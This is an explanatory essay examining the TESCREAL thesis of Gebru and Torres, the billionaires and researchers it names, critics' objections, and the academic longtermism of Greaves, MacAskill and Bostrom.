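# Whom TESCREAL claims describe: technology billionaires, AI company leaders and existential-risk researchers

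## What is the TESCREAL thesis, and which groups of people does it cover?

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI systems, introduced the term in 2023. The TESCREAL thesis is their argument that these ideologies form a single bundle, which carries forward attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

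Some of the people Gebru and Torres place in the TESCREAL bundle openly oppose each other. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, called Eliezer Yudkowsky one of the Antichrist's "legionnaires" in his 2025 lectures on the Antichrist, according to recordings described in Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Yudkowsky is an AI safety researcher who believes that AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, and he wants work on it halted. Yet Thiel once gave more than $1.6 million to the nonprofit Yudkowsky founded, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to Gebru and Torres's work.

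Torres regards the quarrel over AI as a dispute within one worldview. In a June 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes a range of positions from "doomers" such as Yudkowsky to "accelerationists", who want AI developed fast and with little regulation. Torres argues that they all believe advanced technology is the way to a magnificent future, but disagree about whether AGI will deliver that future or destroy it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether such a broad label explains anything.

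### The seven ideologies

Torres arranged the letters in roughly the order the movements appeared. The order matters because Torres argues that each movement grew out of earlier ones.

Transhumanists want to use technology to re-engineer the human body and mind, eventually producing "posthumans" who might live indefinitely or think far better than anyone now alive. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long at Oxford, is a typical transhumanist who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, was libertarian and committed to growth without limit. Max More co-founded its Extropy Institute in 1988, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the movement in the 1990s. Torres concedes in Truthdig that Extropianism is mostly defunct, but keeps the "E" in TESCREAL because later movements inherited its values.

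Singularitarians expect the Singularity, a moment when technology advances faster than people can understand, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself. Ray Kurzweil, the Google researcher who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicts it will happen in 2045. Cosmists have the largest ambitions. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, wrote in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) that humans will merge with machines, copy their minds into computers and learn to engineer spacetime.

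Rationalism in this debate means the community around LessWrong, the website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, rather than the philosophy associated with Descartes. Its members try to reason better by studying probability theory and their own biases, and many concluded that AI was the most important subject to reason about. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. The philosopher William MacAskill helped start the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford in 2011, when the movement's main concern was global poverty.

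Longtermism grew out of effective altruism. Longtermists hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermists hold that the effect on the long-term future is the most important feature of our most consequential choices. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, set out the strong view in a 2019 paper. Much of its appeal comes from the number of people who might one day exist. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. If benefits are simply added up, even a tiny increase in those people's chances of existing would outweigh almost any benefit to people alive today.

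The seven parts of the bundle differ in kind. Torres calls transhumanism its backbone and treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and Cosmism as variations on it. All four are views about what humanity should become. Rationalism is largely a method for thinking and effective altruism largely a method for giving, and a person can practise either without any opinion about posthumans. Torres connects these two to the rest mainly through shared history and members.

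### The argument in *First Monday*

When Torres wrote the Truthdig essay, the academic paper behind it was still an unpublished draft. The online journal *First Monday* published the paper in April 2024 as *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence*.

The paper first objects to AGI on engineering grounds. Nobody agrees on what AGI is. Globaia lists several definitions, including OpenAI's charter, which describes highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin, who once described a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. An engineer can test a translation program by checking its translations, but a system meant to do anything has no particular job to check, and Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test it for safety. This raises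 the question of why so many people in the field treat building it as the obvious goal.

Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes the question Gebru and Torres set out to answer: "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?" This wording presupposes that ideologies drive the race. Torres grants in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls this only part of the picture and the ideologies "no less integral".

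To answer the question, they draw on writing by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and on the financial ties between organisations, and scholarly literature about eugenics, transhumanism and related movements. These sources are good evidence of who read, funded and knew whom, but weaker evidence of causes, since a letter or a donation seldom shows what the same person would have done without the ideology.

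The history begins with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists in what Gebru and Torres call the first wave tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. California had a eugenic sterilisation programme from 1909 to 1979. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to alter people within a single generation. Its supporters deny any link with the prejudices of the first. Gebru and Torres doubt this denial and present the TESCREAL bundle as the leading example of second-wave eugenics. They connect the two waves through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

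Jaiswal lists four properties that, in the paper's account, unite the bundle. One is shared roots and communities. Every ideology in the bundle has close ties to transhumanism and so, through Huxley, to eugenics. The same people also appear in several of the movements. Bostrom appears as a transhumanist, an Extropian and a founder of longtermism, and Yudkowsky as an Extropian, a singularitarian and a Rationalist. This overlap in membership is easy to document. The ancestry matters less, because Huxley's presidency is a poor guide to what a LessWrong reader or a donor to a malaria charity believes today.

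The groups also share a belief that AGI could bring paradise or apocalypse. With the right values, it could solve all of humanity's problems, and with the wrong ones, it could end humanity. Gebru and Torres add that prominent people who warn of the danger still think the possible benefits are worth it. That description fits Yudkowsky poorly, because he wants the work stopped. Torres's evidence for including him is his answer to a question about how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He said that enough must survive to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". The remark is decent evidence that Yudkowsky values the same cosmic future as the accelerationists, but it is no evidence that he wants anyone to hurry towards AGI.

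The charge of discriminatory attitudes is the most serious of the four, and the link to eugenics depends on it more than on Huxley. Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages on the Extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote one of them and apologised for it in 2023, though Torres considers the apology inadequate. Gebru and Torres also cite a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people outbreed more intelligent ones, among the existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. They point to support for Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve* and whose work critics call scientific racism. They also cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system the Centre for Effective Altruism had tried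 out, under which a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points.

Jaiswal quotes the paper's description of such attitudes as "pervasive within the TESCREAL community". The examples show these attitudes in several influential people and in one organisation's experiment, but a handful of ugly quotations cannot show whether they are pervasive among the thousands of people who read LessWrong or give to effective altruist charities.

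The remaining property is influence, and here the paper names its billionaires. Jaiswal gives eight, some of them no longer billionaires:

- Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX
- Peter Thiel
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype
- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI
- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook
- Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum
- Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023
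- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist

Jaiswal writes that the eight people on the list subscribe to the ideologies "and/or their techno-utopian vision of the future", so a person could be listed without accepting any of the seven ideologies. Andreessen did describe himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, possibly as a joke at the critics' expense.

Jaiswal also reports that the eight have together contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. The gifts and investments that Globaia itemises from the paper total less than $2 billion. Most of that is the $1 billion that Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged to OpenAI in 2015 and the $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies put into its rival Anthropic. The larger figure must therefore include much other spending, and the thesis depends heavily on how much of that money counts as funding for an ideology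 rather than a business.

### What the paper recommends, and what it concedes

Gebru and Torres also argue that the pursuit of AGI produces systems with no defined scope, which therefore can't be adequately tested. One of their examples is Galactica, which Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems. Meta withdrew it from public view after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. The systems also use a great deal of energy, data and labour. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. An executive at Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages.

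Gebru and Torres also see the language of safety as part of the problem. In their view, a company that describes AI as nearly human can shift attention from its own conduct to the machine's, and one that warns of extinction can call itself a safety organisation while selling unsafe products. They end by urging researchers to stop trying to build an all-knowing system and to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. This recommendation does not depend on the rest of the thesis, because the objections about testing and underpaid data labellers would apply whether a company's founders wanted to create posthumans or only to raise the share price.

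Gebru and Torres concede in their paper, in a sentence that Jaiswal quotes, that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". They accept that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to the ideologies. According to Globaia, the claim concerns the people who set the goals of the AGI race and fund it. An engineer who has never heard of longtermism is therefore no counterexample, and quotations from minor figures on a mailing list do little to support the claim. The case has to rest on founders and funders. If their reasons for building AGI prove to be mostly commercial or political, the thesis is seriously weakened, even if many of them once attended a conference on the Singularity.

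Torres has since made the causal claim more strongly in *TESCREAL*, an entry for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Society*, which traces the race among DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others to a movement that began in the early 1990s and became enormously influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. On Torres's account, the movement reasons that advanced technology will make it possible to create posthumans who colonise the universe, and that a superintelligent AGI, one that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could do the "paradise-engineering" on humanity's behalf. The movement concludes that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible, while making sure that its builders can control it, because utopia is probably out of reach without AGI.

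In 2023 Torres had placed the ideologies alongside the profit motive, whereas the summary of the encyclopedia entry presents them as the race's "root causes". The reconstruction also makes the difficulty with Yudkowsky clearer than the earlier essay did. He could accept every step except the conclusion, which is the part that would make someone join the race.

### Four groups of people

The TESCREAL label covers people who do very different work. A statement that is true of a venture capitalist may be false of a philosopher, so four groups need separate treatment.

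| Group | Who belongs to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and donors | People who have paid for AI companies, for research on AI's risks, or for both | Thiel, Andreessen, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried |
| Lab leaders | Founders and chief executives of companies building frontier AI | Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk as founder of xAI |
| Safety researchers | People whose published work is on preventing harm from advanced AI, inside or outside a company | Yudkowsky of MIRI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety |
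| Academic existential-risk researchers | Scholars of extinction-level risks of any kind, including pandemics and nuclear war | Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, staff of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |

All eight people on the paper's list are investors, donors or lab leaders. The researchers appear in the argument chiefly as the source of the ideas that the eight supposedly acted on. Evidence about what Musk or Andreessen wants is therefore not evidence about what Ord wants, and the thesis needs some account of how the researchers' ideas reached the eight.

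In that account, several people belong to more than one group. Musk invested early in DeepMind, helped found OpenAI, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments, and founded xAI three months later. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. He also co-founded the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the pause letter. Hendrycks has advised xAI while running a safety organisation.

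Torres, too, has worked among the people the thesis describes. Torres's CV lists a few days as a visiting researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, several months at the Cambridge centre in 2019, and papers co-written with existential-risk scholars. Torres writes in Truthdig about taking part in the movement for a decade before coming to see it as dangerous.

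## Whom do the critics name, and what would make each claim true?

Critics who use the TESCREAL label agree more about which ideologies it covers than about whom to blame. Some mean a handful of billionaires, others the researchers who warn that AI could end humanity, and some mean both.

### Billionaires, safety researchers or both?

In 2023, a Financial Times columnist wrote in *We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries*, which the site Today in the Markets reposted, that many of AI's "wealthiest and most prominent supporters" favoured the TESCREAL philosophies. The columnist thought this explained why some tech figures wanted the public to focus on existential risk rather than present problems such as biased algorithms.

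The journalist Doug Henwood focused on the same people in a 2025 Jacobin interview with Torres, which ZNetwork republished. Henwood described Musk, Thiel, Altman and Andreessen as "part of this club to varying degrees". Torres replied that all of them share the discriminatory attitudes of twentieth-century eugenicists, but cited only Musk's posts about falling populations as evidence. Yudkowsky came up too, as the founder of Rationalism.

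Two other essays also concentrate on billionaires. In *Tech Billionaires, the AI Threat, and Resistance*, the economist Martin Hart-Landsberg (2026) writes that Silicon Valley's oligarchs embrace transhumanist ideologies that celebrate individualism and technological progress above all else. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, the researcher and human-rights advocate Nathalie Maréchal (2026) warns of "billionaire believers in the cult of AI", with Musk as the main example. She is happy to drop the acronym TESCREAL, which puts some colleagues off, and mentions Adam Becker's name for the worldview, "the ideology of technological salvation", and Douglas Rushkoff's, "The Mindset".

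But Maréchal's objections extend beyond billionaires. In May 2026 Maréchal was the guest on *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), a podcast episode criticising a panel Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on AI's existential threat. The panel included Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has no AI company to promote.

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) argue that the AI safety movement neglects racism against Black people. Following Gebru and Torres, they trace this neglect to the movement's roots in eugenics. They quote Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who each ranked extinction above harms such as surveillance or discrimination.

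To measure the neglect, Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

The sorting rules explain some of this. Each paper could go into only one class, and the definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination, so a paper about racist chatbots would normally have counted as ethics even if its authors thought of it as safety work. Silva and Oduro ran another check that avoids most of this problem. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, they found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety. This is decent evidence that researchers treat racism and loss of control over AI as separate subjects, but much weaker evidence that eugenics explains the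 separation, because someone can study loss of control without accepting any of the seven ideologies. Hinton's ranking, for example, requires only the belief that machines might soon become much cleverer than people.

In *Red Lines*, Diana Wallens (2026) groups the chief executives of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic with former employees who have become whistleblowers, and argues that their warnings of a rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. Wallens asks why the companies refuse to shut their systems down if extinction is imminent. That is a fair question for a chief executive, but a whistleblower who has left the company can't shut down its systems, and Yudkowsky has been demanding a shutdown for years.

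### Torres's two tests

Torres's June 2023 essay in Truthdig first defines a TESCREAList as someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle", and later as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". Torres gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples of the later definition.

The second test is much easier to pass. "More than one" can mean two out of seven, whereas "most" means at least four. Endorsing an idea requires believing it, but a job, a donation or an admiring post might be enough to link someone to it. The wording also sets no time limit, so Torres, who spent about a decade in the movement, would pass if old links count.

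Here is how the two tests apply to three well-known people and one imaginary effective altruist, who studies pandemics and gives to malaria charities.

| Person | Endorses most or all of the bundle? | Linked to more than one part? |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Probably not, although he called himself a TESCREAList | Yes |
| Musk | Arguably, on a literal reading of his remarks | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes |
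| Pandemic researcher | No | Only if the far future is part of the motive |

Andreessen passes the loose test because he shares several transhumanist hopes. In a passage that Truthdig quotes, he wrote that AI could "profoundly augment human intelligence" and help people reach other stars. He fits the strict test less well. He denounces AI safety campaigners as an "apocalypse cult", so he is hardly an effective altruist of the kind Torres has in mind. He may not be a singularitarian either. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, argues in Religion News Service's May 2026 report *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* that Andreessen expects AI to change the world in the way the internet did, which is far short of a Singularity.

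Musk is a closer case. His company Neuralink aims to "jump-start the next stage of human evolution", he wants to settle Mars, and he called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Maréchal adds Musk's prediction, made in early 2026, that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. Taken literally, these remarks cover transhumanism, singularitarianism, longtermism and the space-settling ambitions of the Extropians and Cosmists. But one friendly post about a book is weak evidence that he accepts its moral theory. Without longtermism, the claim that he holds "most of the bundle" rests entirely on transhumanism and its offshoots.

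This is a problem for counting ideologies. Someone who accepts transhumanism and its three offshoots has endorsed four of the seven ideologies, a majority, by accepting what Torres considers one basic idea. A committed Rationalist, effective altruist and longtermist with no interest in posthumans doesn't qualify, because three is too few. The strict test therefore picks out transhumanists with cosmic ambitions and excludes many of the people whose organisations and donations make up the rest of the argument.

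Yudkowsky fits the membership test best. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and founded the Rationalist community. In 2000, according to Religion News Service, he wrote that the Singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. He has since changed his mind about helping and is among the fiercest opponents of the AGI race.

The pandemic researcher is based on Brennan's mention of people who work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. They clearly fail the strict test, but whether they pass the loose one depends on their reasons. A researcher who wants to prevent millions of deaths in the next decade is an effective altruist and nothing else on the list. One who does the same work because a pandemic might deprive humanity of its whole future is also a longtermist, and so counts as a TESCREAList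 under the loose test.

Torres later narrowed the label, writing that effective altruists who work entirely on global poverty or animal welfare do not count. The narrower label excludes someone who only gives to malaria charities, but it still includes a longtermist laboratory scientist who has no interest in AI and no wish for anyone to become posthuman.

### Is it fair to bundle these people together?

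Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL concept has some use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything to do with AI policy, but Brennan says their argument rests on shared assumptions: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will become very strange very quickly, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Newcomers to the argument can easily miss these assumptions because neither side states them.

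Brennan compares this with explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. Republicans and Democrats seem to agree on little, but the peasant would notice that both want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, to be free to criticise them, and to live under the same laws. A name for what they share, "liberal democracy", would help the peasant a good deal, though not in predicting which party wanted to cut taxes.

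Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing but dismiss transhumanism. People in these communities talk about "getting off the crazy train" when they decline to follow an argument whose conclusions have become too strange or too terrible. Some worry about AI but reject the view that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one.

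Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree mainly about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think AI might kill everyone within thirty years, whatever they believe about posthumans. This seems right about many researchers who fear for people alive today. It is less convincing about those who would put a tiny reduction in extinction risk ahead of preventing deaths that are certain to happen now, because they need a theory about the value of future people as well as a forecast.

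Brennan's later remarks also weaken the list of shared assumptions in Brennan's essay. If Andreessen expects AI to resemble the internet, he does not expect the future to become very strange very quickly, so he shares less with Yudkowsky than the essay suggested. Brennan objects to being grouped with Andreessen, but still told Religion News Service that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran," to explain that rationalists and effective altruists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are so similar in other ways.

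Other critics think the seven ideologies should never have been grouped together. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Against TESCREALISM* that anyone can discredit an idea by inventing a set that contains it along with several bad ones. He is an effective altruist, and he says that he and most effective altruists he knows couldn't say what about half of the ideologies are. That is a reasonable objection to calling the average donor a TESCREAList, but a weaker one to grouping the movements' founders, because several of them moved from one movement to the next.

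James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms of the ideologies and of Silicon Valley's elite. But in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accuse Gebru and Torres of thinking like conspiracy theorists when linking the ideologies' advocates to support for eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. They also argue that each philosophy has a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and that condemning all of them discourages the left from thinking about the future. They returned to the question of what was wrong with the acronym in *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast about technology and progress.

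Some effective altruists thought the conspiracy charge was unfair. In an online discussion of the essay, one said that including Cosmism was a stretch but that the other movements had obvious links and overlaps. This commenter thought all the other labels fitted both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and asked whether putting people in an unflattering category was a conspiracy theory. Another agreed that TESCREAL was real and thought it was mostly good.

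I'd side with the commenter on this point, were it only a matter of the word "conspiracy".

A conspiracy theory normally involves a secret plan, whereas Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published writing and known donations. Hughes and Sennesh's point about progressive wings is a stronger objection. If some transhumanists are socialists and others are libertarians, knowing that someone is a transhumanist reveals little about their politics, and the charge of discriminatory attitudes needs separate evidence for each person.

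Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out strands in the history of AI that don't suit it. Lazar also blamed Gebru and Torres for the shortage of serious engagement with their work, saying they use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres answered that the concept is relatively new, that scholars increasingly use it, and that polemic is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres added that there is good reason to be upset, given how dangerous and powerful the movement is.

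The complaint about missing history is more important than the complaint about anger, because an angry argument can still be correct. Computer scientists were trying to build machines with human-level intelligence in the 1950s, decades before anyone founded the Extropy Institute. Gebru and Torres therefore have to explain why the race to build AGI began when it did, not just why anyone would want AGI.

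Torres answers the objection that the supposed members of the bundle detest each other by comparing them to a family. Family disputes can be vicious, Torres told Religion News Service, but they take place among people "who share most everything else". Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the two sides to "sects or denominations". Torres also includes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for rapid and unregulated AI development, although it has no letter in the acronym. In Torres's view, its supporters differ from effective altruists about timing but share their ultimate goal of a civilisation spread across many galaxies.

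The reply rebuts the idea that hostility alone disproves a common worldview, since Catholics and Protestants fought wars while agreeing about most of the creed. But it could also make the thesis impossible to disprove, if disagreement never counts as evidence that someone is outside the family. To avoid this, Torres has to say which beliefs a person must reject to be outside it. The obvious candidate is the hope of a posthuman civilisation in space. By that test, Yudkowsky would be inside and the pandemic researcher would probably be outside, whatever either of them thought of Andreessen.

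### Five claims that need different evidence

The TESCREAL thesis and its popular versions combine at least five claims, each about a different set of people. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

| Claim | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Membership | The named person holds, or has real ties to, several of the ideologies |
| Shared assumptions | People on opposite sides of the AI debate hold the same beliefs about humanity's future |
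| Causing the AGI race | The ideologies moved founders and funders to start or speed up the race |
| Safety talk as cover | Warnings about AI protect the people building it from scrutiny |
| Wanting humans replaced | The person hopes for a future without biological humans |

Torres made a very strong version of the causal claim in a 2025 article quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), writing that the AGI race "directly emerged out of the TESCREAL movement". Torres also wrote that building AGI was at first about utopia rather than profit, although profit has since become a significant motive. This version depends more on what founders and early investors believed when they set up DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015 than on anything their companies say now.

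The causal claim could therefore be true of half a dozen founders and false of nearly every researcher. It requires some reason to think that, without these ideas, the race would have started later or gone more slowly, but it doesn't require that the people responsible wanted a race. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky helped to cause something he now wants to stop.

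Statements by people who are raising money are poor evidence of what they believe. Maréchal observes that SpaceX's 2026 pitch to investors depended heavily on the promise of AGI or superintelligence, and calls this typical Silicon Valley hype that nevertheless grew out of sincere beliefs. The pitch alone doesn't show whether the beliefs were sincere, since a good salesman would have made it whether or not he believed it.

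The claim that talk of safety serves as cover appears in the abstract of the 2024 paper, where Gebru and Torres write that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". In the strong form of this claim, the critics are alleging bad faith. Proving that would take a conflict between words and deeds, such as a company that warns of extinction in public while lobbying against the rules its warning would justify. In a weaker form, the warnings help companies whether or not the people giving them intend it. A safety researcher with no product and no shares could be sincere and still draw attention away from a company's treatment of its data labellers.

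Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, give some grounds for keeping the two forms apart. They acknowledge that the commercial value of talk about existential risk complicates the debate, but they also find that researchers working on present harms have a good deal in common with those working on controlling future AI. Both groups tend to think that technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same policies. It would be strange for researchers to hold these positions if their job were to provide the companies with cover.

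Bristow and colleagues also report that some critics use the label against researchers who try to make AI systems follow human intentions, arguing that the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the legitimacy of the research. The researchers' defenders reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its first proponents believed. The defenders have the stronger argument. Bostrom's opinions about race are a good reason to think less of him, but they have no bearing on whether engineers can switch off a powerful AI system that resists.

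The most serious claim is that TESCREALists want humanity replaced. In the Jacobin interview that ZNetwork republished, Torres said that "they're all pro-extinctionist" but distinguished two versions of the view. Torres attributes the first to Thiel, who wants to live forever and keep his body, so his posthumans would be improved versions of people. The second, which Torres says is more common in Silicon Valley, is a digital future inhabited by copies of human minds or by separate AI systems that people had built. Torres considers both versions extinctionist because posthumans would end up in charge instead of humans.

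Religion News Service reports that an early e/acc website included the statement "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." That comes close to confirming the charge against the people who wrote it. The evidence Torres offers there against Yudkowsky includes nothing as plain, and Brennan calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met".

Part of this disagreement is about personal identity. Brennan thinks that a digital copy with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences could still be Brennan, and accepts that Torres may think otherwise. Their answers determine whether a population of copied minds would consist of survivors or of very good imitations of people who had died. Quotations from Yudkowsky or Thiel can't settle that question, but a person's writing can show whether they want everyone to make the change or only want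 to allow it, and whether the future they want has room for people who would rather stay as they are.

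## Does the longtermism that Musk and Bankman-Fried endorsed match the academic theory?

Musk and Bankman-Fried both endorsed longtermism, but only Bankman-Fried belonged to the movement. Musk has praised longtermist writing, but his own reasoning does not much resemble it, and some of his actions conflict with it. Bankman-Fried funded longtermist philosophers, employed one of them, and reasoned very much like a risk-neutral utilitarian, which makes his case more awkward for defenders of the theory.

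### What academic longtermists argue

MacAskill's own definition of longtermism is modest. In an April 2022 post that Musk (2022) later shared, MacAskill announced his book *What We Owe the Future* and described positively affecting the long-run future as "a key moral priority of our time". Someone can accept that and still give most of their money to malaria charities, because there can be other key priorities.

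In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a much more demanding view. They begin with the possibility that we live early in human history. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, it has more than 200,000 years left. Earth may stay habitable for a billion years, and stars will keep forming for trillions.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that all the consequences of an action matter, and that they matter equally whenever they happen. If the expected number of future people is enormous and we can do something now that predictably improves their prospects, that improvement will often outweigh all the action's other effects.

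The second "if" is the easiest part to doubt. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* mentions several ways to try to influence the far future, such as building more stable institutions, shaping moral values or speeding up economic growth. Most of these effects could fade within a few centuries, whereas extinction is permanent, so many longtermists concentrate on preventing it. Many of them consider AI the most likely cause of extinction this century. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out, the practical case for longtermism therefore depends partly on the arguments about AI. If those arguments are weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes.

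Greaves and MacAskill defend two claims, which Thornley's *Summary* sets out separately. Axiological strong longtermism is about which actions have the best results, while deontic strong longtermism is about what people ought to do. The difference matters a lot in Bankman-Fried's case, since stealing might in principle have the best results and still be wrong. To get from the first claim to the second, Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, people ought to choose something close to the best option, as long as it doesn't demand too great a sacrifice or violate a serious moral constraint. Their main example is a donor choosing between charities, who wrongs nobody by picking one over another.

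The 2023 *Summary* also addresses two well-known objections: that nobody can know the far-future effects of their actions, and that the argument depends on tiny probabilities of enormous value. Greaves and Tarsney later conclude, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism, which holds that a few ways of reducing risk are extremely valuable at present. The paper leaves open whether the far future should govern nearly every decision, and whether it would still deserve priority after society had spent vast sums on it.

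The 2019 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" gives critics better grounds for alarm. In it, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that, as a first step, one could often ignore an action's effects over the next hundred or even thousand years and treat them as little more than tie-breakers. They dropped the passage in 2021 but kept the conclusion that far-future effects usually matter most.

### The cost of delay in "Astronomical Waste"

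Bostrom had put numbers on a similar argument much earlier. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, asks how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars, that a future civilisation could get 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations per second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. That gives

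10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> minds at a time.

If each simulated person lives for about a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10<sup>38</sup> possible lives, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> per second. Bostrom's more cautious estimate leaves out simulated minds and allows ten billion biological humans per star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion possible lives per second.

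Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, although he acknowledges that the argument seems to favor speed. For a standard utilitarian, he writes, reducing that risk should be priorities "one, two, three and four". Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. If the resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them. An extra percentage point of existential risk also wastes 1% of the expected total, because it adds a 1% chance of losing everything. Since galaxies last longer than a billion years, Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

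Bostrom's conclusion doesn't require the narrowest kind of utilitarianism, since he allows value to include friendship, noble character or beauty as well as pleasure, and accepts some discounting of the future. But it does require value to keep adding up, to a large extent, as the population grows. In Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022), Torres objects that this treats people as containers for value when each person matters for their own sake. Many philosophers would agree. The objection applies to the whole calculation, whatever it implies about speed.

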